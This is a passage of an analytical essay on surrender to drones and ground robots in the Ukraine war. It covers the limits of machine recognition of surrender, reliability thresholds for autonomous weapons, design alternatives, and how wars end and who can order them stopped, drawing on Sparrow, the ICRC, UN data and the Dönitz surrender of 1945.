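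The Lowy Institute says the Lyman case was probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle. The July case came earlier, though it could be counted as a surrender to the quadcopter that the two men followed.

### More than a hundred prisoners

Fedorov, the defence minister at the time, said that during the winter of 2025–26 more than 100 Russian soldiers "laid down their weapons thanks to the work of unmanned units". He also said that drone operators film these surrenders and escort the men to Ukrainian positions, and his ministry's footage shows some of them doing so. No outside body has confirmed the total, and his wording could include soldiers who surrendered to infantry after a drone had hovered over them, as well as those whom operators led across the front.

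A surrender to a drone can be hard to classify. On the North Slobozhanskyi section of the front, in north-eastern Ukraine, a drone broadcast a message telling Russian soldiers to lay down their weapons, and five eventually surrendered. Khomenko, citing Ukraine's 158th Separate Mechanized Brigade, reports that two surrendered first and then persuaded the other three, who were hiding nearby. The drone's message started the process, but the last three seem to have trusted their comrades more than the broadcast.

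The same problem affects a larger and more recent claim. In autumn 2026 Ukraine said it had captured more than 250 Russians in a single phase of an offensive called Operation Vivaldi. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, prominently mention the remotely controlled ground robots with heavy guns that Ukrainian forces used. The video they describe, which CNN could not verify, shows dozens of men walking single file through a forest, guarded by Ukrainian soldiers. An officer quoted in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) said that Ukrainian troops had completely surrounded the Russians, who were starving, and that whole units gave up together with their officers. That sounds like a very old kind of surrender, and the robots were one of several causes.

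Even if all of Fedorov's hundred cases count, such surrenders are rare compared with the number of machines in use. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots alone carried out 31,398 missions in October 2026. Many of those missions delivered supplies, so the comparison is rough. The published cases are also mostly successes, because Ukrainian ministries seldom post failed surrenders on their channels.

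### Killings during surrender

A person controlling a weapon can recognise a surrender and kill anyway. United Nations (UN) monitors have recorded many killings of captured or helpless soldiers in this war, by both armies but far more by Russia's. Reuters' *UN body reports 'alarming rise' in Russian execution of captured Ukrainian soldiers* (2025) cites their statement that they had received reports of 79 executions in 24 incidents since the end of August 2024. Russian troops shot many of the victims on the spot after they had surrendered or been taken into custody.

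By June 2026 the UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) had verified that Russian forces had executed 129 Ukrainian prisoners and others hors de combat since February 2022, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths* (2026). OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in Ukraine* (2026) puts the number executed by Ukrainian forces at 30 up to November 2025, most of them in 2022 and early 2023. In one of the later cases, Ukrainian soldiers killed a severely wounded Russian on capture in the Zaporizhzhia region in October 2025.

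These totals do not separate drone attacks from close-range shootings, so they cannot show how often an operator has killed someone who was trying to surrender to a drone. Such killings would be hard to document, since the best evidence would usually be the attacking unit's own video. The totals still count against the assumption that human control is enough to protect people who surrender, because most of the killings the UN describes had nothing to do with poor sensors.

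A surrendering soldier may also be in danger from his own side. The 158th Brigade said that Russian commanders fired on one of their men as he tried to give himself up. NV's source, the chief of staff of the Ukrainian corps that ran Operation Vivaldi, said Russian forces try to kill their own soldiers when they see them surrendering, and that he would otherwise have had more prisoners. These accounts all come from Ukrainian officers, and the UN totals cover only killings by the enemy. They are plausible, though, and the drone procedure adds to the danger. Either side can easily recognise a surrendering man as he walks slowly across open ground behind a quadcopter, hands raised, and if the drone's battery dies he has to stand there and wait.

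A soldier who surrenders to a drone still risks ill-treatment after he reaches Ukrainian soldiers. Of the 137 prisoners of war in Ukrainian hands whom OHCHR interviewed, 77 described torture or ill-treatment, such as blows with fists or plastic sticks, during interrogation, transfer or time in transit sites. Nearly all the returned Ukrainian prisoners whom UN monitors interviewed for the June 2026 report described torture or ill-treatment in Russian captivity. A drone may film the surrender, but it will usually have left before anyone questions the prisoner.

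### Nobody to take the prisoner

The Wisconsin's drone crew asked what to do with the prisoners, and that question is still difficult. A captor has to search a prisoner for weapons, guard him, treat his wounds and move him out of danger. A quadcopter can film him and show him where to go. An armed robot can partly guard him by threatening him while its link and battery last, but it cannot search under his coat for a grenade. In the Ukrainian cases that officials or operators describe in any detail, soldiers took custody of the prisoners within walking distance of where they surrendered.

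Ground robots can also carry people. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how operators in Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps sent a remotely guided ground robot to fetch Antonina Horuzha, a 77-year-old woman who was struggling to leave the ruins of Lyman on foot. They had attached a scrap of blanket with the words "grandma, sit down", and she rode out on the robot. Operators also use such robots to evacuate wounded soldiers. One could presumably carry a prisoner too, if he was willing to go and the operators accepted that nobody had searched him.

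Article 41(3) of Additional Protocol I requires captors to release prisoners they cannot evacuate because of unusual conditions of combat, and to take all feasible precautions for their safety. The standard example is a small patrol deep in enemy territory that cannot take prisoners along or spare anyone to guard them, but still may not kill them.

It is debatable whether the rule covers surrender to a machine. The duty to release a man arises only once he has fallen into the enemy's power, which may not be true of someone with his hands up in front of a drone. The conditions may also not count as "unusual" if an army routinely sends machines without soldiers. These doubts change little in practice, because a clear surrender already protects him from attack. If nobody can come for him, the operator has to let him go. The duty to take precautions for his safety would be harder to meet, especially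 if his own side shoots men who surrender. Somebody would also have to tell him that he was free to leave, or he might stay for fear that leaving would look like an attempt to escape.

Sparrow, crediting Shane Dunn of Australia's defence science organisation, describes a further problem that arises when soldiers surrender to an autonomous weapon and no crewed unit is close enough to take them prisoner. He thinks they would be within their rights to pick up their weapons and rejoin the war after a reasonable time, though he does not say how long that is. Soldiers who know this could surrender to the machine to save their lives without permanently weakening their side. Their enemy would know it too, and might come to treat every surrender to an autonomous weapon as a trick, a prospect Sparrow calls disastrous.

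The accounts from Ukraine do not describe this happening. Fights there have mostly taken place close enough to Ukrainian positions for a prisoner to walk in, and the operators have a strong reason to bring him in, because Ukraine can exchange him for one of its own soldiers in Russian captivity. That would change if the fighting were farther away. During Operation Vivaldi, according to the commander of the Third Army Corps, Ukrainian forces dropped armed robots more than ten kilometres behind the Russian lines. A Russian who surrendered to one of those robots might have had to walk ten kilometres with his hands up, through territory his own army held, before he met anyone who could take him prisoner. Most people would probably lower their hands before getting that far.

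## Whether a machine can recognise a surrender

To spare someone who surrenders, an autonomous weapon would have to use sensors and software to do what Ukraine's drone operators do by watching video. This takes roughly five steps: finding a person in the image, working out the position of his limbs, classifying what he is doing, inferring what he intends, and judging whether he is pretending. Researchers have measured machines' performance on the first three steps fairly well, though mostly with people acting out movements in peacetime, but have hardly measured it on the last two.

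The consequences of an error depend on where in this chain it happens. A weapon that attacks people will not attack a man it fails to detect, but it will kill him if it detects him and misses his raised arms. Improving only its ability to detect people therefore makes it more dangerous to those who are surrendering.

### Finding a person and seeing his arms

*FlyPose* (Farooq, Brenner and Stütz, 2026) describes a system for drones flying at heights of up to 40 metres. One network draws a box around each person, and a second estimates the positions of 17 points on the body inside it, such as the wrists, elbows and knees. The system ran on a computer from the same Nvidia Jetson Orin family as the one investigators found in the Zaporizhzhia drone, and took about 20 milliseconds to process one person. A drone diving at 20 metres a second takes five seconds to cover its last 100 metres, enough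 time for more than a hundred such estimates, so computing speed is no longer the main obstacle.

Distance is still a problem. In an early test on a standard set of drone images, the detector scored 53.6 on large objects, 40.0 on medium ones and 18.4 on small ones. These scores are not percentages of people found. They run from 0 to 100 and combine how many objects the detector finds, how many false alarms it gives and how tightly its boxes fit. Cluttered backgrounds often caused false alarms. Raising the confidence threshold, the usual remedy, made the detector miss distant people.

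Arms cause particular trouble. When the camera looked straight down, the detector often left an extended arm out of its box or included a background object that resembled an arm, and the second network receives only what is in the box. The system also performed poorly with people who blended into the background and with several people close together, which matters because soldiers wear camouflage and often surrender in groups. Farooq and colleagues found that estimated poses were less reliable in thermal images, which a weapon would need at night, than in colour images.

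They remark that detecting a distant person may be enough for most applications. That range is the most dangerous for a weapon, because its software can detect a man but not what he is doing with his hands. A designer could forbid a strike until the software has located both hands, and the picture improves as the drone gets closer. But smoke or branches can hide a man's arms throughout the drone's descent, and a steep dive brings the camera towards the angle from which arms are hardest to see.

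### Classifying the action

Software has recognised fixed signals from the air for years. *UAV-GESTURE* (2019) reported 91.9 per cent accuracy on 13 aircraft-handling signals, which ten people performed outdoors in front of a hovering drone. They knew the signals and were trying to perform them properly, whereas a frightened soldier climbing out of a trench may do neither.

A harder test uses UAV-Human, a collection of drone videos showing 119 people performing 155 actions in 45 settings, by day and night (*Heatmap Pooling Network for Action Recognition from RGB Videos*, 2025). In *UAV-OVO* (2026), Xia, Zhang and colleagues sorted these videos by camera angle and added some new ones. They trained models only on footage shot with the camera pointing no more than 30 degrees below the horizontal, then tested them on 3,100 videos from these shallow angles and 3,100 from steeper ones, with the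 same mix of actions in each set. One strong model correctly classified 66.45 per cent of the shallow videos but only 33.94 per cent of the steep ones. Another model's accuracy fell from 68.45 to 25.45 per cent. Their correction for the problem raised the best steep score only to 35.55 per cent.

Guessing among 155 actions would be right less than 1 per cent of the time, so even the scores on steep-angle footage are well above chance. They are not estimates of how often a weapon would miss a surrender, because separating surrender from everything else is probably easier than naming one action out of 155, and training on steep-angle footage would presumably help. But if an army tested a recogniser from one angle and then flew it at another, the recogniser could lose half its accuracy without the army knowing.

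Wounds make recognition harder still. For *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) used a drone to film British cadets acting out injuries, to build a system that helps medics decide whom to treat first. The system chose among six actions and was right 71.4 per cent of the time from video alone, and 85.7 per cent when the cadets also wore sensors for heart rate, breathing, posture and movement. These figures are five sevenths and six sevenths, and nearly all the other scores are sevenths too, so the test may have involved as few as seven clips. The percentages therefore mean little, and the higher one depends on sensors that enemy soldiers will not be wearing for an attacker.

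Two versions of the system recognised limping, collapsing, running and crawling, but one mistook an arm injury for a collapse and the other mistook a head injury for an arm injury. One network relied heavily on the hand raised to the head to recognise a head injury, and that pose is similar to a gesture of surrender. Confusing the two would do no harm if the weapon spared both the wounded and the surrendering. It is more worrying that Ahmad and colleagues count crawling as a sign that a soldier is uninjured, because a man with a shattered leg also crawls.

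### Intention and pretence

Sparrow argued in 2015 that recognising surrender means recognising a publicly expressed intention. In his analysis, a surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting and submit. He also intends the enemy to see this, and to make it so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable. If the soldier is sincere, giving the sign is itself the surrender, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. A machine that detects two raised arms still has to work out what they mean.

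Raised hands can mean different things. *FR-GESTURE* (2026) presents twelve hand signals that rescue workers can use to direct a robot. In that set, raised hands mean "I need help", and hands raised with the palms crossed above the head mean that the operation is finished. The law has no list of surrender signals for a developer to consult. The ICRC also notes that a wounded soldier may gesture incoherently because of pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to get medical care.

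Vision-language models, which take in images and text together, might do better here. They could in principle combine a man's posture with the words on a cardboard sign and with what happened a minute earlier. *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (2026) sets out a benchmark for such models on pictures from low-flying drones. A test of surrender would need footage of people surrendering, and of fighters who look as if they might be. The models may also be too large to run on a drone. Farooq and colleagues could not get their most accurate pose network to run on the drone's computer, and capable vision-language models are usually much larger. A drone could send its pictures to a bigger computer elsewhere, but with a link good enough for that, it could usually send them to a person too.

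Detecting pretence is the hardest step, because a good fake looks exactly like a real surrender until the soldier picks up his rifle. If a unit "surrenders" and then opens fire as soon as the weapon turns away, software could plausibly register the deception. Sparrow points out that this would not be enough to justify attacking the unit the next time it put its hands up. The weapon would have to establish with certainty that the first surrender was fake and that the soldiers intended to deceive it again. Human soldiers cannot see whether a surrender is sincere either, but they can stay in cover and give orders. A drone with a loudspeaker could do some of this, but a small drone that explodes on its target usually has only one short encounter with the person below.

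### The forecast and the missing test

Sparrow expected recognising surrender to remain difficult for robots for "perhaps the next several decades", partly because even the best computer vision in 2015 could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving machine in natural light. That reason is largely out of date. UNITED24 Media reports that a Ukrainian tool called Vezha automatically spots targets in roughly 50,000 drone video streams and helps the army detect thousands of potential targets a month. Sparrow's other reason, that the signs of surrender depend on context and can be faked, is less dated because faster and sharper vision does not reveal what a gesture means.

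No public test appears to have measured how well any machine recognises surrender. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), the closest proposal, suggests using war videos from the internet to train software to recognise from people's posture and situation that they are protected. It reports no error rates.

Enough footage probably exists to test whether a machine can recognise a surrender. Ukrainian operators film surrenders to drones, and Ukraine already lets outside developers train AI on its war footage without handling it. According to UNITED24 Media, developers submit their code to a secure platform, where the training takes place. Ukraine could test a surrender recogniser the same way and publish the results without releasing any video. The test would have to include failed surrenders, which are probably much scarcer in the archive than successful ones.

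### How reliable is reliable enough

Soldiers miss surrenders too, so it is not obvious how well a machine should have to recognise them. Sparrow describes three standards. The lowest is the performance of actual soldiers in the field, including those who are careless or do not bother to check. The next is the performance we can reasonably expect from soldiers, which is that of soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether an enemy has surrendered. The highest is near perfection. He says "near" because no amount of testing can prove that a system will never fail.

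The choice depends partly on moral theory. According to Sparrow, people who think the laws of war are justified by the suffering they prevent should accept the lowest standard, because a machine that recognises surrender better than actual soldiers do saves lives. People who think a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked should insist on at least the middle standard, because he is owed no less protection when the attacker sends a robot. The argument for near perfection is that a machine need not share the limits of human eyesight and attention. Sparrow does not choose among the three. The middle standard seems the most defensible, because it is close to what Article 41 already requires of soldiers, which is not to attack anyone they "should" recognise as out of the fight.

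Applying any of these standards requires error rates, and a single accuracy figure would not be enough. Suppose a weapon encounters 1,000 people, of whom 20 are surrendering and 980 are still fighting. Its recogniser catches 95 per cent of the surrenders and misreads 5 per cent of the fighters as surrendering. These numbers are invented, but the assumed performance is better than the published results on drone video.

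The recogniser catches 19 of the 20 surrenders, so the weapon attacks one person who has surrendered. It also mistakes 49 fighters for people surrendering, and the weapon spares them. Of the 68 people spared, 19, or 28 per cent, have surrendered. A commander who saw that most of the people spared were still fighting would be tempted to make the recogniser stricter about what counts as a surrender.

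He could do this by setting the software to require stronger evidence before it counts someone as surrendering. The table compares the original setting with a looser and a stricter one.

| Setting | Surrenders caught | Fighters misread | Surrendered people attacked | Fighters spared | Surrender readings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 20% | 0.2 | 196 | 9% |
| Original | 95% | 5% | 1 | 49 | 28% |
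| Strict | 80% | 1% | 4 | 10 | 62% |

For every 5,000 people the weapon met, the strict setting would kill four who had surrendered, and the loose setting would kill one. The strict setting still looks much better to the commander, because it spares only about 10 fighters and is usually right when it identifies a surrender, while the loose setting lets a fifth of the fighters go.

Overall accuracy would not reveal this. The original setting classifies 95 per cent of the 1,000 people correctly. A weapon that treated everyone as a fighter would score higher, at 98 per cent, because it would classify the 980 fighters correctly and misclassify only the 20 people surrendering. Developers who trained a recogniser only to maximise overall accuracy could therefore end up with one that almost never recognised surrender.

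A stricter threshold is a poor defence against feigned surrender. Suppose that a tenth of the fighters, 98 people, fake surrender whenever the weapon appears. The recogniser responds to the gesture, so at the original setting it spares about 93 of them, along with 44 of the other fighters. Only 12 per cent of the people it reads as surrendering really are. The strict setting raises that only to about 16 per cent, because the pretenders make the same gesture as people who are really surrendering. It also still quadruples the number of surrendered people killed.

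The reliability of a surrender reading also depends on the share of people who are surrendering. If 200 of the 1,000 were giving up, as might happen when an army surrounds a starving unit, 83 per cent of the surrender readings at the original setting would be correct. The weapon would still attack ten of the 200.

A surrendering soldier may also meet more than one weapon. If he has to walk past ten, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing his surrender, his chance of being attacked is about 40 per cent. In practice the errors would not be independent. If all ten carried the same software, they might all recognise him, or all miss him because of smoke or the odd way he holds his arms. A shared error like this could kill a whole group that surrendered together, so swarms are more worrying than the error rate of a single drone would suggest.

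### Human and machine judgement

The ICRC holds that only humans can reliably assess the context of a soldier's gesture. It argues that a soldier laying down his weapon and raising his hands could produce similar sensor inputs to one about to shoulder a weapon and attack.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, disagrees. He argues that because a soldier has to make his surrender clear, the attacker does not have to guess what he is thinking. Most recognised gestures also make the soldier less able to fight, such as putting down a rifle. Wood concludes that machines can reliably recognise these patterns and that some existing weapons already do. Trabucco and Heller had made a similar argument in *Beyond the Ban*, saying that recognising surrender requires only the recognition of certain actions, not sensitivity to context, and that machines would eventually be able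 to do this easily if they could not already. They were answering Umbrello and Wood, whom they read as claiming that machines could not do it, so Wood seems to have moved much closer to his critics' view.

Wood and his former critics are mostly right about the law, but context still matters, because whether a sign is clear can depend on the circumstances, as the disagreement over white flags shows. The ICRC's example is a problem of perception. A still picture might not separate the two soldiers, but a few seconds of good video should show whether the hands are empty, and a machine could in principle make that judgement. Even Sparrow, whom the ICRC cites on this point, says that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could do whatever humans can do here.

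Both sides have very little evidence about surrender itself. The ICRC supports its warning about misread surrenders with a 2015 article by Sparrow, which contains no experiments. Wood supports his statement about existing weapons with two pieces, also from 2015, about South Korean sentry guns, and his own note says only that these guns "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender. None of these sources gives an error rate, so Wood's "reliably" and the ICRC's "only humans" are both assertions.

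Trabucco and Heller have better evidence about human failings. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles that the United States lost. They also cite an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. In Afghanistan, American soldiers mistook sickles for guns and shot at a group cutting grass, killing one and injuring four, all between six and seventeen years old. A machine does not feel fear, fatigue or a desire for revenge, and the absence of revenge matters given the killings of prisoners in Ukraine.

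These examples show that humans make terrible mistakes, but not that machines make fewer. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that they found no systematic comparison of the two, and they call for one. It should compare the machine with a drone operator looking through the same camera, since he is the person it would replace, rather than with an infantryman in a trench, who sees and hears different things. The operator also has options that a simple recogniser lacks. At the dugout in the Kharkiv region, beckoning with a quadcopter removed most of the remaining doubt.

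Present evidence supports the ICRC's practical conclusion better than its general claim that only humans can ever recognise a surrender, which may well be wrong. Nobody has publicly shown that a weapon can meet even Sparrow's lowest standard, and anyone who wants to use one against people should have to show that first. Wood is more cautious than his remark about reliability suggests. He accepts that weapons used against people arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise who is out of the fight, unless commanders use them in a way that avoids the problem, such as for single strikes.

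### Ways round the problem

If machines cannot yet be trusted to recognise surrender, designers might find ways to avoid the need for them to do so. Sparrow examined several in 2015, and some look different today.

One option is to make the weapon request a person's permission to attack. Sparrow objects that it would have to do so before every attack, because a weapon that requests permission only when it detects a possible surrender will still attack when it misses one. A weapon that always needs permission is no longer autonomous, and it is useless when the enemy jams the link. His objection is correct, but its force depends a good deal on the threshold for referring a case to an operator. At the loose setting in the table, the weapon would refer about 216 of the 1,000 people, 196 of them fighters, and attack a surrendered person only once in every 5,000 encounters. The operator could approve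 attacks on most of those fighters. If the link failed, the weapon would have to hold fire in the doubtful cases, but an army would lose far fewer attacks than if all of them needed permission.

Another idea is a surrender beacon, which would send an agreed signal on an agreed frequency. It would suit ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, which already carry radios, and it would also help human attackers recognise a surrender. Sparrow finds it hard to imagine every infantryman carrying one, and harder to imagine every insurgent doing so. A soldier whose beacon was lost or broken could not surrender to the machine unless it also recognised the ordinary signs of surrender, which is the problem the beacon was meant to avoid. It is also easier to fake a surrender by pressing a button than by walking into the open without a rifle. The signal might alert the soldier's own commanders, which would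 be dangerous if they shoot soldiers who surrender.

Designers could also restrict what the weapon attacks. John Canning, an early American advocate of this approach, suggested programming autonomous weapons to attack only uncrewed machines, only forces that are firing, or only the enemy's weapons and not the people holding them. A soldier who is firing has clearly not surrendered, but troops would soon learn to stop firing when such a weapon approached. Attacking only equipment would still endanger people, because a shot that disables a tank's gun can kill the crew. Canning also imagined robots that would cut up rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Sparrow doubted that this was practical, and his doubt seems justified.

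He also thought that armies would have little reason to build autonomous weapons that could attack only other autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine has since made it much more attractive to limit autonomous weapons to uncrewed targets. Both sides now fly huge numbers of drones, and a weapon that attacks only flying drones will almost never encounter someone trying to surrender. Attacking ground robots is riskier because some carry wounded soldiers.

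The ICRC would allow a wider range of targets, namely objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This limit greatly reduces the problem but does not remove it, because tanks and warships have crews who may surrender. Their conventional signs of surrender are larger and more standard than a person's gestures, though, and a developer could build them into the software as a reason not to fire.

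Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is rare or easy to detect. His best example is the American CAPTOR, a mine that lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected an enemy submarine. It attacked only submerged submarines, so it would not attack one that surfaced to surrender, even without recognising the surrender. A crew that announced its surrender by underwater telephone and stayed submerged would still be at risk. The difficulty almost disappears in air combat, but only because aircrews can hardly surrender.

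## How wars end and who can end them

A weapon can respond to a stop order only if someone with the authority to issue it has decided to stop the war. Governments often take years to reach that decision, many never formally announce it, and some lose the power to carry it out.

### Why governments settle

The usual explanation treats war as a form of bargaining. The American political scientist James Fearon set out the standard version in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agreed on who would win could both do better by accepting roughly that result without fighting. When they fight anyway, it is usually because they disagree about who is stronger or cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

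Disagreement about which side is stronger can keep a war going. Suppose countries A and B are fighting over territory worth 100 to each. A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning all of it, B puts A's chance at 40 per cent, and each expects to lose another 10 by fighting on. A will accept no less than 60 (70 minus 10), and B will give up no more than 50 (40 plus 10), so they keep fighting. After some months of battle, A's estimate falls to 60 per cent and B's rises to 50. A would now accept 50 and B would give up 60, so a deal giving A anything from 50 to 60 could end the war. A deal becomes possible once the gap between the two estimates, multiplied by the value of the territory, is no bigger than the two sides' combined expected losses from fighting on.

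Battles change each side's estimate of who is stronger, because it is harder to fake a victory than to bluff in negotiations. But that explains short wars better than long ones, since governments should not need years of stalemate to learn who is stronger. In *How Wars End*, Reiter (2010) adds that a government may not trust its enemy to keep a settlement, fearing that the enemy will use the peace to prepare a surprise attack. The government may then fight for total victory whatever its losses, because an enemy it has annexed, occupied or given a new regime cannot break the settlement.

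By Reiter's count, about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 ended this way. Slantchev, a political scientist who reviewed the book, asks how the other three quarters ended if distrust was the cause. Reiter answers that a government may lose hope of winning, expect much higher costs, capture ground that makes the enemy less dangerous, or find an outside power to guarantee the peace. Slantchev finds this reasonable but incomplete, because it does not explain why governments had to fight before they could find a guarantor, for example.

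Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that a leader who expects prison, exile or death after even a modest defeat has little to lose by gambling on a longer war. He used this to explain why Germany's government expanded its aims during the First World War as its prospects got worse. Elizabeth Stanley's *Paths to Peace* describes leaders who profit from a war, leaders who receive poor information about it, and leaders who want to stop but whose allies or domestic rivals prevent them.

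The Korean War shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. For its last fifteen months the front barely moved, and the only issue blocking a ceasefire was what to do with prisoners of war. Reiter thinks the United States held out because a full exchange would have returned many more soldiers to the Communist side, but Slantchev knows of no evidence for that. Stanley emphasises the role of Stalin, who was benefiting from the war and died in March 1953, a few months before the armistice. Slantchev outlines a possible third explanation, in which President Eisenhower's threat to extend the war to China mattered more, and warns that theories this general can fit almost any history. Such theories are more useful for identifying what can keep a war going than for predicting when it will stop.

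Fred Iklé, an American strategist, complained in *Every War Must End* (1971) that governments plan their campaigns in detail but give little thought to how the fighting will finish. A government that fights with soldiers can make up for this later, because commanders can send them new orders. If it launches weapons that cannot receive orders, it has to plan beforehand how they will stop.

### How wars have ended

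The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden keeps the most widely used records of how armed conflicts end. It counts a conflict as active in any year when fighting between a government and an opponent kills at least 25 people. The *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook* (Kreutz, 2021) lists six outcomes: a peace agreement, a ceasefire, victory for the government, victory for its opponent, the disappearance of one of the parties, and "low activity". Low activity means only that deaths have fallen below 25 a year. The rebels may be nearly beaten, or they may be reorganising, exploring talks or fighting one another.

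Low activity has become the most common way for conflicts to end. Its share of endings rose from about 20 per cent in the 1970s to nearly 70 per cent in the 2010s, according to Vision of Humanity's *The Rise of Endless Wars*. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2025* (2025) reports that decisive victories fell from 49 to 9 per cent of endings over the same period, and peace agreements from 23 to 4 per cent. Most of these conflicts are civil wars, and many are small, so the figures are less informative about a war like the one in Ukraine. However, Vision of Humanity also finds a decline in victories among major conflicts.

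Wars between states more often end in an agreement, though many do not. *How wars end* (2022), from the Dutch research centre HCSS, counts 63 such wars between 1946 and 2005. One side clearly won in 21 per cent, 30 per cent ended in a ceasefire and 16 per cent in a peace agreement, which leaves a third with no clear winner and no settlement. Abroad Review's *How Do Wars End?* counts only 52 wars over a longer period, 1946 to 2023, but 72 endings. Of these, 33 came through diplomacy, and in the other 39 one side won or the war petered out. Researchers evidently disagree about what counts as a war or an ending.

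Formal peace treaties have become rare. In *The Demise of Peace Treaties in Interstate War* (2013), Fazal found that states ended their wars with treaties far less often after about 1950. She argues that the growth of the law of war has made states more reluctant to sign treaties, because a government that signs one more or less admits that it was at war and that all of that law applied to it. In *Where Have All the Peace Treaties Gone?* (2013), she asks how anyone will know that a war has ended if states give up these formalities.

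Even in hindsight, researchers often cannot tell exactly when a conflict ended. UCDP grades its end dates on a seven-point scale, and only the top grade means the day is certain. If researchers know only the month, they enter its last day, and if they have no end date at all, they enter 31 December. They can identify low activity only after a further year with fewer than 25 deaths. They recorded the Algerian rebel group GIA as having stopped in 2003, although it carried out occasional attacks in 2004 and 2005.

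Many wars therefore have no single dated event that a machine could detect or that its owner could announce to it. This matters less with soldiers, because a war can fade out without any declaration as commanders order fewer attacks and patrols go out less often. An autonomous weapon that is already active does not scale back its activity in this way. If it has a receiver, its owner could still switch it off without any agreement with the enemy, but when a war fades out there is no obvious day on which to do it.

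### An authority that can order a stop

When a war ends by agreement or capitulation, someone has to be able to make the losing side's forces comply. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, made this point in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which is excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). In 1945 the United States could have gone on destroying Japan, but it wanted a Japanese government that could order the soldiers scattered across the Pacific islands to surrender. Otherwise they might have held out indefinitely, continuing a lost war or living as bandits. Japan's leaders could no longer win, but their ability to give that order still gave them some bargaining power.

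Schelling's other example is from 1847, when General Winfield Scott stopped his American army outside Mexico City. Scott accepted the argument that if he advanced, Mexican officials might flee the capital, "leaving no one with whom to negotiate". An attacker who destroys the enemy's leadership may remove the only people who could end the war.

One objection to Schelling's point is that the leader may be the person refusing to end the war. If Stanley is right, Stalin's death helped to end the Korean War. Schelling's point still holds, but in a narrower form. Removing a leader can bring peace closer if the troops will obey the successor.

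### The Dönitz government, May 1945

Nazi Germany is a good example because its leader was an obstacle to peace and left a successor. Hitler would not allow surrender in any form, according to the Australian War Memorial's *Terms of surrender*. Before killing himself on 30 April 1945, he named Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz as head of state. The choice surprised Dönitz and others. One SS general reportedly responded, "Who is this Herr Dönitz?", according to the National WWII Museum's *Nazi Germany's Last Leader*.

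Some German forces stopped without waiting for a national surrender. Those in Italy and the survivors of the Berlin garrison surrendered on 2 May. Forces in the Netherlands, Denmark and north-western Germany surrendered to the British army on 4 May. Dönitz did not contact General Eisenhower, the supreme Allied commander in the west, until 5 May, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe*. He was delaying to move as many soldiers and civilians as possible out of reach of the Soviet army. He also hoped for a separate peace with the western Allies, but they insisted on unconditional surrender to all the Allies at once.

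General Alfred Jodl signed that surrender at Reims on 7 May. Dönitz then told Germans by radio that he had ordered the High Command to surrender all forces in all theatres, and that hostilities would cease at 11 p.m. on 8 May, according to a press report reproduced in the history forum thread *America at war! (1941–)*. Germany surrendered again in Berlin on 9 May because of quarrels between the Soviet Union and its allies (Blakemore, 2020). Although this was one of the clearest endings to a war in modern history, it could be dated to 7, 8 or 9 May.

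The Allies did not arrest Dönitz and his ministers until 23 May. He had prolonged the war as long as he could, but if the Allies had killed him on 2 May, they would probably have had to deal with one German army at a time or wait for another successor who was even less well known. The separate surrenders suggest that most of those armies would have given up fairly soon anyway, because Germany was close to collapse. Losing the one man who could order everybody to stop would matter more in a less complete defeat.

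When Karl Dönitz succeeded Hitler in 1945, his order to stop fighting still had to reach the troops, and people had to carry it out. German soldiers could recognise him as the new head of state because they heard him on the radio and their officers accepted him. An autonomous weapon would respond only to the proof of authority its designers had programmed it to accept. If only the dead leader's staff held the codes, his successor might have the legal right to end the war but be unable to stop the weapons.

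### What machines change

Autonomous weapons could make wars harder to settle by reducing the losses each side expects from fighting. In the example of the two countries, after several months of battle A puts its chance of winning at 60 per cent and B puts A's chance at 50. Each expects to lose 10 by fighting on, so they could settle, because A would accept as little as 50 and B would give up as much as 60. If machines did most of the fighting and the expected loss fell to 3 each, A would accept no less than 57 and B would give up no more than 53. The war would then continue, even though neither side had become more confident or hostile.

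This follows from the theory, and no war has yet tested it. It also depends on the combined losses of both sides. A weapon that spares its owner's soldiers may kill more of the enemy's, so the total might not fall. Bombed cities and ruined economies would still push governments to settle. But where distrust keeps a war going, lower losses would also make it easier to pursue total victory, which, in Reiter's account, distrustful governments already want.

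Autonomous weapons would also remove the pressure to end a war that comes from troops who mutiny or desert. The Russian army largely disintegrated in 1917, and a mutiny by German sailors in the autumn of 1918 helped bring down the Kaiser. A leader who fears for his life after a defeat, as in Goemans's argument, could keep fighting for longer if he depended less on people willing to die for him.

The effect on promises is harder to predict. Autonomous weapons would not break a ceasefire out of anger or revenge, so if they reliably obeyed a stop order, the enemy would have less to fear from rogue units and more reason to trust the government's promises. But the enemy would also have to believe that the order was real and would not be reversed. An army that sends its soldiers home needs weeks or months to call them back, and the other side can usually see it happening. A government could store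 a hundred thousand drones in warehouses and reactivate them overnight, which would allow the surprise attack that Reiter's distrustful government fears. IDOS (2015), a German development research institute, considers the orderly demobilisation of fighters the most important factor in keeping the peace after civil wars, but it is not clear what the equivalent would be for software.

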